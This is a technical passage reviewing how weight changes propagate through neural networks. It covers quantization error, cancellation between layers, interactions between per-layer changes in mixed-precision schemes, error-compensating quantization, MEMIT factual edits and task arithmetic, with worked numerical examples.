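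### A constant that works outside the linear range

The noise floor was easy to predict from G. Across thirteen trained architectures, their product averaged 1.45, with a coefficient of variation of 14%. For GPT-2 it was between 1.01 and 1.13. Someone who measures G at full precision can therefore estimate how much noise the network will tolerate without running it at that noise level.

Despite this success, the remainder may still be large at the noise floor. A product of 1.45 corresponds to a predicted KL of 1.45²/2, or about 1.05, a very large change in the output probabilities. Tarawneh notes that collapse typically happens at noise levels between 0.1 and 0.8, far above the levels used to measure G. The constant relates a first-order measurement to an accuracy measured well outside the small-noise limit, and it holds because the networks break down in similar ways. Width-32 MLPs without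 residual connections are an exception. Their noise floor falls faster with depth than G predicts, and Tarawneh suggests that second-order terms matter most there.

If G describes a linear response, measuring it with 0.2% noise and with 1% noise should give the same value. In GPT-2 and the three larger Pythia models, the ratio of the first measurement to the second was between 0.99 and 1.01. It was 1.56 in Pythia-160m and 1.87 in Pythia-70m, where five times as much noise changed the output by only 2.7 times as much. Tarawneh suspects that a few extremely large activations cause the nonlinearity, and makes no prediction for these two models.

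Passing the check is a fairly weak guarantee, because it compares the sizes of the output changes, and an error at right angles to the estimate barely changes the size. If such an error is 10% as long as the estimate, it lengthens the total by only 0.5%. Pythia-410m passed with a ratio of 1.01, yet the product of its noise floor and G was 3.73, a result Tarawneh can't explain.

### Inherited error and new error

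A changed layer alters the stream both by responding to the shift from earlier layers and through its own new weights. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) splits the total exactly into these two parts. The split depends on whether one changes the input or the weights first, so the paper averages the two orders.

If a single weight goes from 2 to 2.2 while its input goes from 1 to 1.2, the output rises from 2 to 2.64, a shift of 0.64. Changing the input adds 0.4 with the old weight and 0.44 with the new one, so the inherited part of the shift is the average, 0.42. Changing the weight adds 0.2 with the old input and 0.24 with the new one, so the new part is the average, 0.22. The two parts add up to 0.64. This method divides the interaction term, which is the product of the two changes (0.04), equally between them.

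For vectors a (inherited) and b (new), the squared length of the total gives three terms:

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2·a·b

Vlassis and colleagues divide each term by the squared length of the original activation. The last term is negative when the new error points against the inherited one. Computing a and b requires running both the original and the changed layer on both the original and the changed input, so this method can be used to analyse a measured shift but not to predict one.

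They applied the split to models with 760 million weights, trained with six different optimisers, after rounding the weights and the linear layers' inputs to four bits. In nearly all cases, most of the error was inherited, and the new and interaction parts were small. This partly reflects how finely they divided the network. They treated each normalisation, residual addition, linear layer and activation function as a separate module, and modules they didn't quantize add no new error. Even if every module added an independent error of the same size and passed old errors on unchanged, 98% of the squared error at the fiftieth module would be inherited.

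Vlassis and colleagues define a module's gain as the inherited error after it divided by the total error before it, where each error is measured as the square of its size relative to the activation. A gain of 1.21 means that the error grew by 10% relative to the activation. For a linear layer, the gain depends almost entirely on alignment, which is how strongly the matrix stretches the error compared with the original activation. Rounding hardly changed the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector.

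Models trained with the Muon optimiser had the highest gains in their linear layers, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. All the 760-million-weight models had the same validation loss before quantization. After quantization, the Muon model averaged 50.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 59.2% for AdamW and 59.3% for Shampoo. Yet the Muon models had the fewest extreme activations at full precision, which usually suggests that a model will be easy to quantize. The total relative error at the end of the network predicted accuracy much better than the usual measures of extreme values did. These results suggest a link between gain and accuracy, but six optimisers are too few to establish it.

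### Layers that correct each other

Layers can have low gain because they partly undo what earlier layers did. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine was about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or positively aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

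A cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 entries. When Patrawala and colleagues compared adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B on different tokens, the cosine averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. But a negative cosine does not by itself show that a layer would reduce the shift from an edit. If a layer always added the same vector, that vector could point against the previous layer's output, yet the layer's Jacobian would be zero and every shift would pass through unchanged.

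To test whether the next layer responds to such changes, Patrawala and colleagues also multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and measured what the next layer added. The larger the factor, the more strongly the next layer's output opposed the contribution, and the cosine between the two changed almost linearly with the factor. The next layer's derivative captures this response, so the first-order estimate should include it, at least for small changes.

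The Jacobian shows which directions a layer corrects. Patrawala and colleagues average the Jacobian G with its transpose and compute the eigenvectors of the result. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the layer responds to a small shift along v by adding λ times that shift along v, so the component along v is multiplied by 1 + λ. An eigenvalue of −1 removes the component, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 increases it by half.

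About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. The researchers looked at the fifty eigenvectors along which the previous layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5 in pairs of layers with correction, and around 0 in pairs without it. A single layer can therefore erase a shift in one direction and amplify it in another. The gain for an edit depends on the direction of its own shift, which may differ from the direction of the layer's ordinary contribution.

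A shift can survive even when the average of G and its transpose has an eigenvalue of −1, because averaging discards rotations. Suppose G has rows (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Its average with its transpose has both eigenvalues equal to −1. But I + G has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so it turns every shift by 90 degrees. This removes the component along the original direction but leaves the length unchanged, so the gain is exactly 1. Finding the gain for a particular edit requires applying the full I + G to the shift.

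Patrawala and colleagues also checked how accurately the Jacobian predicts a layer's response. They scaled the previous layer's contribution up or down by as much as half and found an error of around 5% for changes of less than a tenth. This is a percentage of the change in what the layer adds to the stream, not of the whole shift in the stream. If the layer's response is half as long as the incoming shift, the error is 2.5% of that shift. Small errors in each layer can still add up to a large error across the network. Over 30 layers with a gain of 1, they would total 75% of the shift if they all pointed the same way, or about 14% if they were independent.

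### Correction and self-repair

In the same experiment, multiplying a layer's contribution by zero removed it from the next layer's input. For several early layers, the next layer then switched from opposing the contribution to adding some of it back. Patrawala and colleagues connect this with self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for the removal of an earlier part. They caution that the two effects may have different causes, since such removals don't occur in normal use.

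The first-order estimate can capture some self-repair. If the stream is (3, 4) and an ablation removes the 3, the normalised stream goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). The second entry rises by 0.2 because the stream is shorter. The derivative predicts this compensation but overestimates it at 0.29, and it predicts that the first entry falls by 0.38 instead of 0.6.

The estimate misses the compensation entirely if it comes from a component that was switched off. Suppose a main component outputs m = 2 and a backup outputs ReLU(1 − m), which is zero. Removing the main component makes the backup output 1, so the total falls from 2 to 1. The estimate predicts a fall of 2, because the backup's slope at m = 2 is zero. A small reduction in m would not reveal the backup either. So even if layers smoothly correct small shifts, the estimate may still be wrong for an ablation, or for an edit large enough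 to disable a component.

### The dispute over cancellation

Quantization is a practical test of whether errors cancel, because it changes nearly every weight matrix at once. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 layers, to a four-bit format. The rounded matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.9955 with the originals, which corresponds to a change of roughly a tenth of each matrix's norm. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

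Small rounding errors don't fully explain this. A randomly initialised copy of the same architecture had almost identical rounding errors in its weights, but its final activation shift was 5.5 times as large, or 6.7 times as large relative to the length of the stream. The shift in the random network grew roughly as the 0.8 power of depth. Independent errors of equal size would grow as the square root of depth, so later layers must have added larger errors than earlier ones.

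Chen and colleagues write the shift after a layer as the old shift δ plus the change Δu in what the layer adds. The squared length of the shift therefore increases by

‖Δu‖² + 2·δ·Δu

In the pretrained model, the second term was mostly negative and cancelled 50.2% of the first term's total over the first 48 layers. In the random network, it did not exceed 0.16% of the first term in any layer. The opposition between old and new errors developed during pretraining. Chen and colleagues found the same mechanism in other Qwen3 models, OLMo3, Gemma3 and a mixture-of-experts model.

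This cancellation alone is too weak to explain the gap between the two networks, because halving a squared length reduces the length by only 29%. The pretrained model must also have smaller values of Δu to begin with. An intervention supports the idea that the cancellation and the smaller values are connected. In layers 17 to 48, Chen and colleagues kept the length of Δu but turned it at right angles to the old shift. This raised the final relative error to 2.94 times its previous value, partly because later layers then added larger errors. Reversing Δu wherever it had opposed the old shift raised the error to 8.41 times its previous value.

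The size of these effects probably overstates how much cancellation contributes, because turning a layer's response by 90 degrees removes its correction and also adds a new error of the same size. If the old shift is 1 and a layer responds with −0.3, the shift falls to 0.7. Without the response, the shift would stay at 1, and with the response turned by 90 degrees, it grows to about 1.04. These extra errors can build up over 32 layers.

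Tarawneh found no cancellation between new and inherited errors in MLPs or convolutional networks rounded to six bits. The share of the squared new error cancelled by its interaction with the inherited error averaged −0.01 in MLPs, with a spread of 0.11, and had a median of −0.05 in convolutional networks. A negative share means that the errors reinforced each other, here only slightly.

The two results may be compatible, because they appear to use different definitions of new error. For Chen and colleagues, Δu includes the layer's response to the old shift as well as the error from its own rounded weights. To first order,

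Δu ≈ G·δ + n

where n is the error the layer would produce with its original input. Tarawneh separates an inherited component from a new one, and seems to count the response G·δ as inherited.

Damping of only 2% per layer can look like substantial cancellation or none, depending on the measure. Suppose the old shift has length 1, the layer reduces it by 2%, and the layer's own rounding adds an error of 0.3 at right angles to it. Then Δu has a component of −0.02 along the old shift and one of 0.3 across it. By the measure of Chen and colleagues, the interaction is −0.04 and ‖Δu‖² is 0.0904, so 44% of the new error cancels. By Tarawneh's measure, the inherited error is 0.98 and the new error of 0.3 is at right angles to it, so nothing cancels.

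If damping is the explanation, it comes from the layers' Jacobians, so the first-order estimate already includes it. The correction that Patrawala and colleagues found in language models would be a natural source. In OLMo 7B, this correction was absent after 5% of pretraining and had begun to emerge by 21%. Tarawneh measured something similar in MLPs without residual connections. Those trained with noise multiplied inherited error by 0.96 to 0.98 per layer, while those trained normally multiplied it by 1.01 to 1.05. Over 24 layers, a gain of 0.97 per layer roughly halves an error, and a gain of 1.03 roughly doubles it.

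The disagreement could still be real. Tarawneh's networks were small image classifiers with little training, and the cancellation test left out the language models and rounded activations as well as weights. Measuring G·δ and n separately in one pretrained language model would show whether the old shift is damped, whether fresh rounding errors oppose it, or both. This matters for prediction because damping applies to any edit whose shift points in a direction the network corrects, while opposition from fresh rounding errors would depend on the particular set of weight changes.

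Correction between adjacent layers can't be the only source of robustness, because GPT-2 lacks it, yet its largest version tolerates twice as much noise as its smallest. Robustness also doesn't imply that the first-order estimate is accurate. Chen and colleagues report a final shift of about 15% of the stream's length in one comparison and an average of 24.5% across three datasets, and the shift is nearly all a change of direction. In the earlier normalisation example, a perpendicular shift of 20% produced a 10% remainder in a single step. A four-bit model can therefore keep almost all of its accuracy while its activations move to the edge of the linear range or beyond.

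## How changes in different layers interact

Fine-tuning, quantization and many factual edits change several weight matrices at once. Even someone who knows the exact effect of each change on its own may not get the joint effect by adding them up. The interaction term of two weight changes measures the gap:

f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

Here f can be any later activation or a single number such as the loss. The term f(first) is its value when the network contains only the first change, and f(neither) is its value in the original network.

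In the chain of three weights (w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 3, with an input x = 1), the output starts at 3. Raising w₁ by 0.2 gives 3.3, and so does raising w₂ by 0.05. Making both changes gives 3 · 0.55 · 2.2 = 3.63, a rise of 0.63, while the separate effects sum to 0.60. The extra 0.03 is w₃·Δw₂·Δw₁·x = 3 · 0.05 · 0.2 · 1.

The interaction can also be as large as the effects themselves. Doubling w₁ adds 3 to the output and halving w₂ removes 1.5, but doing both leaves the output at 3, so the interaction is −1.5. *Same, Same But Different* (Meller, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2019) uses changes that cancel. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a channel by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, although the first-order estimate would predict a shift in the output. The method enlarges the smaller channels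 this way before rounding, which makes the rounding errors relatively smaller.

### The number of terms

In a linear network with k changed layers, the new output contains the product

(Wₖ + ΔWₖ)·…·(W₂ + ΔW₂)·(W₁ + ΔW₁)

Multiplying out means choosing either W or ΔW from each of the k brackets, which gives 2ᵏ products. One of them is the original product, so the shift has 2ᵏ − 1 terms. For three layers, three terms contain one change, three contain two, and one contains all three. The first-order estimate keeps only the k terms with a single change. A nonlinear network also has one term for each group of changes, but these terms are not matrix products. Each term is the group's joint effect minus the terms for all the smaller groups within it.

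Suppose a chain has 32 weights and each grows by 1%. The output grows by a factor of 1.01³², or 37.5%, while the first-order estimate is 32%. Of the missing 5.5 percentage points, 5.0 come from the 496 pairs of changes, 0.5 from the 4,960 triples and less than 0.04 from all the larger groups together. For k aligned changes of relative size c, the pairs add about (k − 1)·c/2 times the first-order estimate. Small changes in many layers can therefore interact as much as large changes in a few.

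If each weight instead rises or falls by 1% at random, the first-order terms partly cancel and typically add up to 5.7%. The interactions also partly cancel and typically add up to 0.2%, which is about 4% of the first-order shift, compared with 17% in the aligned case. Rounding errors are closer to the random case, so their interactions could be weak even when a fine-tuning change of the same total size produces strong ones.

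### Where interactions come from

One source of interaction is the product term ΔW₂·δa, which arises because the later change acts on an input that the earlier change has shifted by δa. This term appears even in a linear network, and it accounts for the 0.03 in the chain. In a nonlinear network, the earlier change also alters the derivatives of later layers, so those layers respond differently to the later change.

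Squaring the chain's output shows both effects. The squared output starts at 9. Either change alone raises it to 3.3² = 10.89, and together they raise it to 3.63², or about 13.18, an increase of 4.18. The first-order estimate of that increase is 3.6, and the table breaks down the difference.

| Part of the shift | Size |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate for both changes | 3.60 |
| Curvature along each change separately | 0.18 |
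| Second change acting on a shifted input | 0.18 |
| Steeper slope of the squaring layer | 0.18 |
| Higher-order terms | 0.04 |

The slope of the squaring layer is 6 at the original input of 3, but 6.6 once the first change has raised that input to 3.3. The second change raises the input by another 0.3, so it adds 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 more to the layer's output than it would have without the first change.

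It takes very little extra work to include the shifted input. When propagating a shift δ through a matrix that has also changed, one can multiply it by the new weights instead of the old ones:

new shift = (W + ΔW)·δ + ΔW·a

In the chain, this gives a change of 0.2 after the first weight, 0.55 · 0.2 + 0.05 · 2 = 0.21 after the second and 0.63 after the third, which is exact. With the squared output it gives 6 · 0.63 = 3.78, still less than 4.18, because the slope of 6 comes from the original network. The result is also no longer linear in the weight changes, so it can't be split into one contribution per layer. Accounting for the changes in slope requires second derivatives or a run of the changed network.

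For two rank-one changes, u₁·v₁ᵀ in an earlier layer and u₂·v₂ᵀ in a later one, the shifted-input term is approximately

u₂·(v₂·M·u₁)·(v₁·a)

where M is the Jacobian from the output of the first matrix to the input of the second. The number v₂·M·u₁ measures how strongly the second change reads the direction that the first one writes. Two unrelated directions among 4,096 have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so two unrelated edits usually interact weakly. Edits that training has fitted together have no such protection.

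A null-space edit leaves the output for an input a unchanged because ΔW·a = 0, but this guarantee can also fail when the input shifts. The earlier edit that raised one write-matrix entry from 2 to 2.5 had no effect on the output for the input (0, 3). If fine-tuning an earlier layer moves that input to (0.4, 3), the edit shifts the output by 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. Anyone who fine-tunes the layers below an existing null-space edit would need to record the protected inputs again and recompute the projection.

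### Adding up rounding errors

Work on quantization has the most measurements of additivity, because engineers want to choose which layers to quantize to fewer bits without testing every combination. Meller and colleagues analyse two linear layers and find four noise terms at the output. Three come from rounding the first layer's weights, its output and the second layer's weights. The fourth is the product of the first layer's noise and the second layer's rounding error, which they treat as negligible in most practical cases.

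Whether the product term can safely be ignored depends on the number of bits. A rough calculation assumes that the weights are normally distributed and rounded to an evenly spaced grid within four standard deviations of zero. The typical rounding error is then 0.9% of a typical weight at eight bits, 14% at four and 58% at two. If two such layers have independent errors of relative size r, the product term is r/√2 times the size of the first-order terms together, or 0.6% at eight bits, 10% at four and 41% at two. Modern methods reduce these numbers by using finer grids for small groups of weights, but the product term still grows faster than the errors.

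In *Exploring Neural Networks Quantization via Layer-Wise Quantization Analysis*, Gluska and Grobman (2020) quantized one layer of an image classifier at a time, measured each loss of accuracy, and compared the sum over all layers with the loss in the fully quantized network. To get larger losses, they rounded random subsets of layers to four bits and the rest to eight. For ResNet18, the sum was a good predictor of measured losses up to about 10%. Their explanation assumes, as Zhou and colleagues (2017) did, that the errors in different layers are independent, small compared with the activations, and zero on average.

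The third assumption fails for MobileNets, a family of small image classifiers. Many of their layers compute each output from only a few weights, so the rounding errors don't average out and the mean activation shifts. The errors of neighbouring layers then interact strongly, and the sum underestimates the total loss. Gluska and Grobman also warn against applying the method to networks trained with rounding, because such training adapts the weights to the errors and makes the errors in different layers dependent on each other.

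Even so, testing layers separately can be enough to find the worst one. In ResNext26, another classifier, nearly all the damage came from a single layer with a few extreme weights. Clipping that layer's weights raised accuracy from 74.28% to 75.91%, close to the original network's 76.08%. Clipping the weights in every layer lowered accuracy to 71.88%.

### Interactions between pairs of layers

At lower precision, interactions between pairs of layers matter when choosing which layers to compress. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming* (Deng, Sharify and colleagues, 2023) expands the loss to second order. The interaction of layers i and j is then Δwᵢᵀ·Hᵢⱼ·Δwⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to one weight from each layer. The paper's method, CLADO, estimates this term without computing Hᵢⱼ, by measuring the loss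 with layer i rounded, with layer j rounded and with both rounded, and taking the differences.

The table shows their examples of choosing the two layers that do the least damage when rounded. Layers were rounded to two bits in ResNet-34 and four bits in ResNet-50.

| Network and layers | Sum of separate loss increases | Interaction | Joint increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 12 and 19 | 0.255 | +0.018 | 0.273 |
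| ResNet-34, 22 and 23 | 0.394 | −0.140 | 0.254 |
| ResNet-50, 19 and 24 | 0.038 | +0.008 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, 19 and 25 | 0.042 | −0.002 | 0.040 |

In both networks, adding the separate effects picks the wrong pair. For layers 22 and 23 of ResNet-34, the sum is 55% too high. These two layers are in the same residual block, and interactions between different blocks are much smaller in these examples. This gives some support to the method in *BRECQ* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2021), which adjusts the rounding of one block at a time and accounts for dependencies only within that block.

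Interactions between blocks can still add up because there are so many pairs. *Pack-PTQ* (2025) describes block-by-block adjustment as setting the second derivatives between blocks to zero, and reports clearly better results from adjusting several blocks together. Deng and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 15% over earlier methods for choosing bit-widths. Measuring every way to assign one of two bit-widths to each layer of ResNet-34 would take about 34 billion evaluations, while measuring all the pairs takes one GPU-hour.

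Two weight changes can interact in the loss even when their effects on the activations add up exactly. Near a minimum, the loss grows roughly with the squared length of the output shift. If two changes each shift an output by 0.1 in the same direction, the squared shift is 0.01 for either change alone and 0.04 for both together, so the interaction is 0.02. The −0.140 in the table could therefore mean that the rounding errors of two layers partly cancel at the output, which a first-order estimate of the activations would predict.

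In *IMPQ*, Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025) account for interactions between layers when choosing two or four bits for each layer of a language model. They start with every layer at four bits, lower the layers to two bits one at a time in a random order, and record how much the loss rises at each step. Averaging a layer's contributions over many orders estimates its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each participant's share of a joint result. In the chain of three weights, the first change contributes 0.30 and the second 0.33, whichever order they come in, so each has a Shapley value of 0.315 and the two add up to the full 0.63. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) points out that a layer's Shapley value equals its separate effect if the errors add.

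The reported gains are large, as measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). At an average of 2.01 to 2.5 bits per weight, the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 model had a perplexity of 48.5, compared with 189.6 with a method based on first derivatives. At 3.5 to 3.99 bits, a three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model had a perplexity of 17.1, compared with 24.8 with a method that counts extreme weights.

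These comparisons don't isolate the value of the interaction terms. The competing methods rank layers by gradients, extreme weights or changes in activations, whereas Zhao and colleagues measure the loss of quantized models directly, which could improve the ranking on its own. Their estimate of the interactions is also questionable. They use the covariance between two layers' contributions over the random orders, but with only two layers, this covariance is the same for positive and negative interactions of equal size. In the chain, it is −0.000225 whether the interaction is +0.03 or −0.03.

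### The linearity theorem

At moderate precision, a much simpler rule may be sufficient. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, predict the perplexity of a quantized model as

new perplexity ≈ old perplexity + Σ αₗ·tₗ²

where tₗ is the size of the weight change in layer l divided by the size of the layer's weights, both measured by the Frobenius norm. The constant αₗ depends on the layer but not on the rounding method. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report that the formula predicts perplexity well between three and eight bits. Choosing a bit-width for each layer then becomes a standard budgeting problem that takes seconds to solve.

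The theorem's predicted damage from each layer is proportional to the square of that layer's error tₗ, so halving the weight change in a layer reduces its predicted damage to a quarter. Despite its name, the theorem therefore doesn't describe the first-order estimate. It assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of perplexity, where the first-order effect on perplexity is zero. Unbiased rounding, whose errors average to zero, makes this assumption unnecessary. The theorem also assumes that perplexity varies smoothly near the trained weights.

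Most of the additivity comes from the third assumption. Malinovskii and colleagues scale the matrix of second derivatives by the size of each layer's weights and assume that the result is nearly diagonal, with one constant per layer. This makes the entries linking different layers close to zero, which rules out pairwise interactions between layers. It also makes all directions within a layer equally important. They report checking the assumption on language models.

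With randomised rounding, the same sum can hold on average for a different reason. If the errors in two layers are independent and average to zero, the expected value of Δwᵢᵀ·Hᵢⱼ·Δwⱼ is zero even when Hᵢⱼ is large. The interaction can still raise or lower the loss of any single rounded model. This argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning.

The theorem is compatible with the earlier finding that the norm of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, because Malinovskii and colleagues rotate the weights randomly before rounding. This spreads the errors over all directions, and a norm is a reasonable measure of such noise. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that the theorem concerns the relative error in a layer's weights, which matches the error in the layer's output only if the inputs are equally strong in all directions. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the common practice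 of minimising each layer's output error on sample texts. It also predicts an average over many texts, so it can be accurate even when the activation shift on a single text contains large interactions.

### Correcting later layers for inherited error

Layer-by-layer quantization normally rounds each layer's weights so that they reproduce the layer's own output. Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, argue that this lets errors grow from layer to layer, especially at low precision. Their method adjusts each layer before rounding so that it compensates for errors in its input.

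For one weight, the calculation is simple. Suppose a weight of 0.5 originally received an input of 2 and produced 1, but rounding in earlier layers has changed the input to 2.2. A weight of 1/2.2, or about 0.455, would restore the original output, so the method rounds 0.455 instead of 0.5. For a whole matrix and many sample inputs, the target is

W* = W + α·W·(X − X̂)·X̂ᵀ·(X̂·X̂ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of X are the original inputs, and those of X̂ are the inputs in the partly quantized network. The strength α ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1. The correction uses least squares because the same matrix must apply to every sample. The correction can therefore remove only the part of the inherited error that is linear in the new inputs.

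Arai and Ichikawa also stated a guarantee that correction never increases the output error. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, refutes it with two weights of 1. With rounding errors of +0.1 and −0.1 and no correction, the output is 1.1 · 0.9 = 0.99, because the two first-order effects cancel and only the interaction of −0.01 remains. With correction, the second weight becomes 1/1.1 − 0.1, or about 0.809, and the output is 0.89. The output error rises from 0.01 to 0.11 because correction removes the inherited error that had been cancelling the new one. If both rounding errors are +0.1, correction reduces the output error from 0.21 to 0.11.

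This example fixes the second rounding error in advance, but in a real quantizer the error depends on the number being rounded. Guo therefore gives a second example with actual rounding. The three weights are 7/5, 2 and 18/25, the grid is {0, 1, 2, 3}, and a ReLU follows each layer. For an input of 1, the original output is 1.4 · 2 · 0.72 = 2.016.

| Layer | Original weight | Rounded without correction | Corrected target | Rounded with correction |
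|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.672 | 1 |
| Output | 2.016 | 2 | | 3 |
| Output error | | 0.016 | | 0.984 |

In the second layer, the corrected choice is better locally because the original output was 2.8, which is closer to 3 than to 2. But the third layer would then need a weight of 0.672 to match the original output, and the nearest grid value is 1. Without correction, the errors in the first and third layers almost cancel. If the original third weight were 1.1, correction would instead help, reducing the output error from 1.08 to 0.08. In the original example, a correction strength of one half in the second layer gives a target of 2.4, which rounds to 2 and avoids the error added by full correction.

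A three-weight chain on a four-value grid can disprove a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often correction fails in practice. For linear networks of any depth, Guo proves that correction doesn't increase the mean squared output error if each new rounding error averages to zero given all the earlier errors, and if correction doesn't change how rounding errors spread. In simulations of small linear networks with 64 layers and mean-square rounding noise of 1% per layer, the uncorrected error was about 87 times as large as the corrected one.

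The proof doesn't extend to ReLU networks. Noise can switch units on or off, and even when it doesn't, the least-squares correction can move error between samples. A unit that is off for one sample blocks any error on that sample, so moving the error to a sample where the unit is on makes the output worse.

Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Guo rounded the weights of two eight-billion-weight language models to four bits and found that correction with a fixed strength of one half beat uncorrected rounding in every test. But no rule for choosing the strength consistently beat a simpler layer-by-layer rule. Choosing the strength to lower the whole network's loss on sample texts did not reliably lower the loss on new texts. Correction therefore looks like a good default, but its benefit has to be measured on the finished network.

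### Spreading one factual edit over several layers

The editing method MEMIT (Meng and colleagues, 2022) inserts facts by changing the MLP down-projections of several neighbouring layers, and it depends on how a shift travels between layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and criticise one of its steps in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*.

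MEMIT first searches for the vector that makes the model give the new answer when added to the stream at the last edited layer, L. Let the columns of R be these target shifts, one for each new fact. At each edited layer l, let the columns of K₁ be the down-projection's inputs for the new facts and those of K₀ its inputs for existing knowledge. A least-squares problem then balances the new outputs against the old ones, and its solution is

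ΔWₗ = Rₗ·K₁ᵀ·(K₀·K₀ᵀ + K₁·K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Rₗ = R/(L − l + 1)

For a single fact with input k and no protected knowledge, an update with this aim reduces to the earlier formula for a chosen shift, Rₗ·kᵀ/‖k‖². The K₀ term makes the edit smaller in directions that existing knowledge uses heavily.

In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8 in order. Before each edit, it recomputes the layer's inputs and the part of the target shift still missing, then divides that remainder by the number of layers left to edit, so the divisors are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Layer 4 gets a fifth of the target. If that shift reaches layer 8 unchanged, four fifths remain, and layer 5 gets a quarter of that, which is again a fifth of the original target. The even split therefore assumes that each shift passes down the residual stream nearly unchanged, with a gain of 1 and no rotation.

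Recomputing the missing part lets the procedure work with a different gain, but it splits the change unevenly between layers. Suppose each layer shrinks any shift passing through it by 20% without changing its direction, and every edit produces its intended local shift. The first edit then delivers only 8% of the target to layer 8, and the next three deliver 12%, 17% and 25%. The last layer must supply the remaining 38%, almost twice its intended share. The correction between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in Llama 3 makes some such loss likely, though the amount depends on the direction of the shift.

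Li, Wang and colleagues added a single layer's share to its MLP output, left all other layers unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose on 200 facts from CounterFact. In Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the rise was close to 1 only for the last layer. It was below 0.7 for the others, and below 0.1 for the first edited layer. When they searched for a separate target vector at each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

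The low scores can occur even if no shift is lost between layers, because the first layer receives only a fifth of the target and probability doesn't rise in proportion to the shift. Suppose the new answer starts 5 logits behind its only rival and the full target puts it 5 ahead, raising its probability from 0.007 to 0.993. A fifth of the target, even if it arrives intact, reduces the deficit to 3 logits and raises the probability by only 0.04, while half the target would raise it by 0.49. This example reproduces the reported pattern.

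Two other results are harder to explain in this way. The cosine similarity between the distributed output vectors and the separately computed ones was lower in layers farther from the last one, which suggests that the best direction changes from layer to layer. In single-layer edits, the separately computed targets were more than three times as successful at changing the answer, although the early layers again received only a fraction of the target in this comparison.

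A theorem in the same paper gives an upper bound on the error in each edit. The bound grows with the distance L − l, but it exaggerates this growth. By the formula for Rₗ, the part of the target omitted at layer l is (L − l)/(L − l + 1) of R, which never exceeds R, whereas the theorem uses the factor L − l. At a distance of four layers, the omitted fraction is 0.8, but the theorem uses 4. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a growing upper bound doesn't show that the error itself grows.

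Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last of the chosen layers and computes a separate target for each. Across twelve experiments with three models and two datasets, it improved four editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, by 35.59% on average. This is good evidence for BLUE as an editing method, but BLUE changes both the targets and the number of edited layers, so we can't tell from these results which change caused the gain. Measuring the shift that reaches layer L after each of MEMIT's edits would test the underlying assumption directly.

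### Adding the weight changes of two fine-tuned models

Interactions also determine whether separately trained weight changes can be combined. A task vector is the full set of weight changes from fine-tuning a model on one task. Ilharco and colleagues reported in 2022 that adding two task vectors to the original weights, a practice known as task arithmetic, often gives a model that can do both tasks. Since each task vector changes many layers, any layer's change for one task can interact with the changes in every other layer for the second task.

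In the linearised model, these interactions are zero by construction. Task vectors A and B shift its output on a text x by J(x)·A + J(x)·B, where J(x) is the Jacobian with respect to the weights. But zero interaction isn't enough for task arithmetic to succeed. If A raises the correct answer's logit by 2 on a text from task A and B lowers it by 3, the effects add exactly, yet the logit falls by 1 overall. Task arithmetic also needs J(x)·B to be small on the texts of task A, and J(x)·A to be small on those of task B.

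In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) call this separation of effects weight disentanglement. They found that ordinary fine-tuning happens outside the linear range, so linearity alone doesn't explain why task arithmetic works. Even so, training the linearised model from the start made task vectors combine better, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on the individual tasks. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement* also uses linearised models and adds a curvature penalty to keep the tasks' effects separate.

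Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe a related pattern, cross-task linearity, in models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Averaging the weights of two such models gives activations in each layer that are approximately the average of the two models' activations. This result is about activations, so it is more relevant to predicting a shift than a test of accuracy is.

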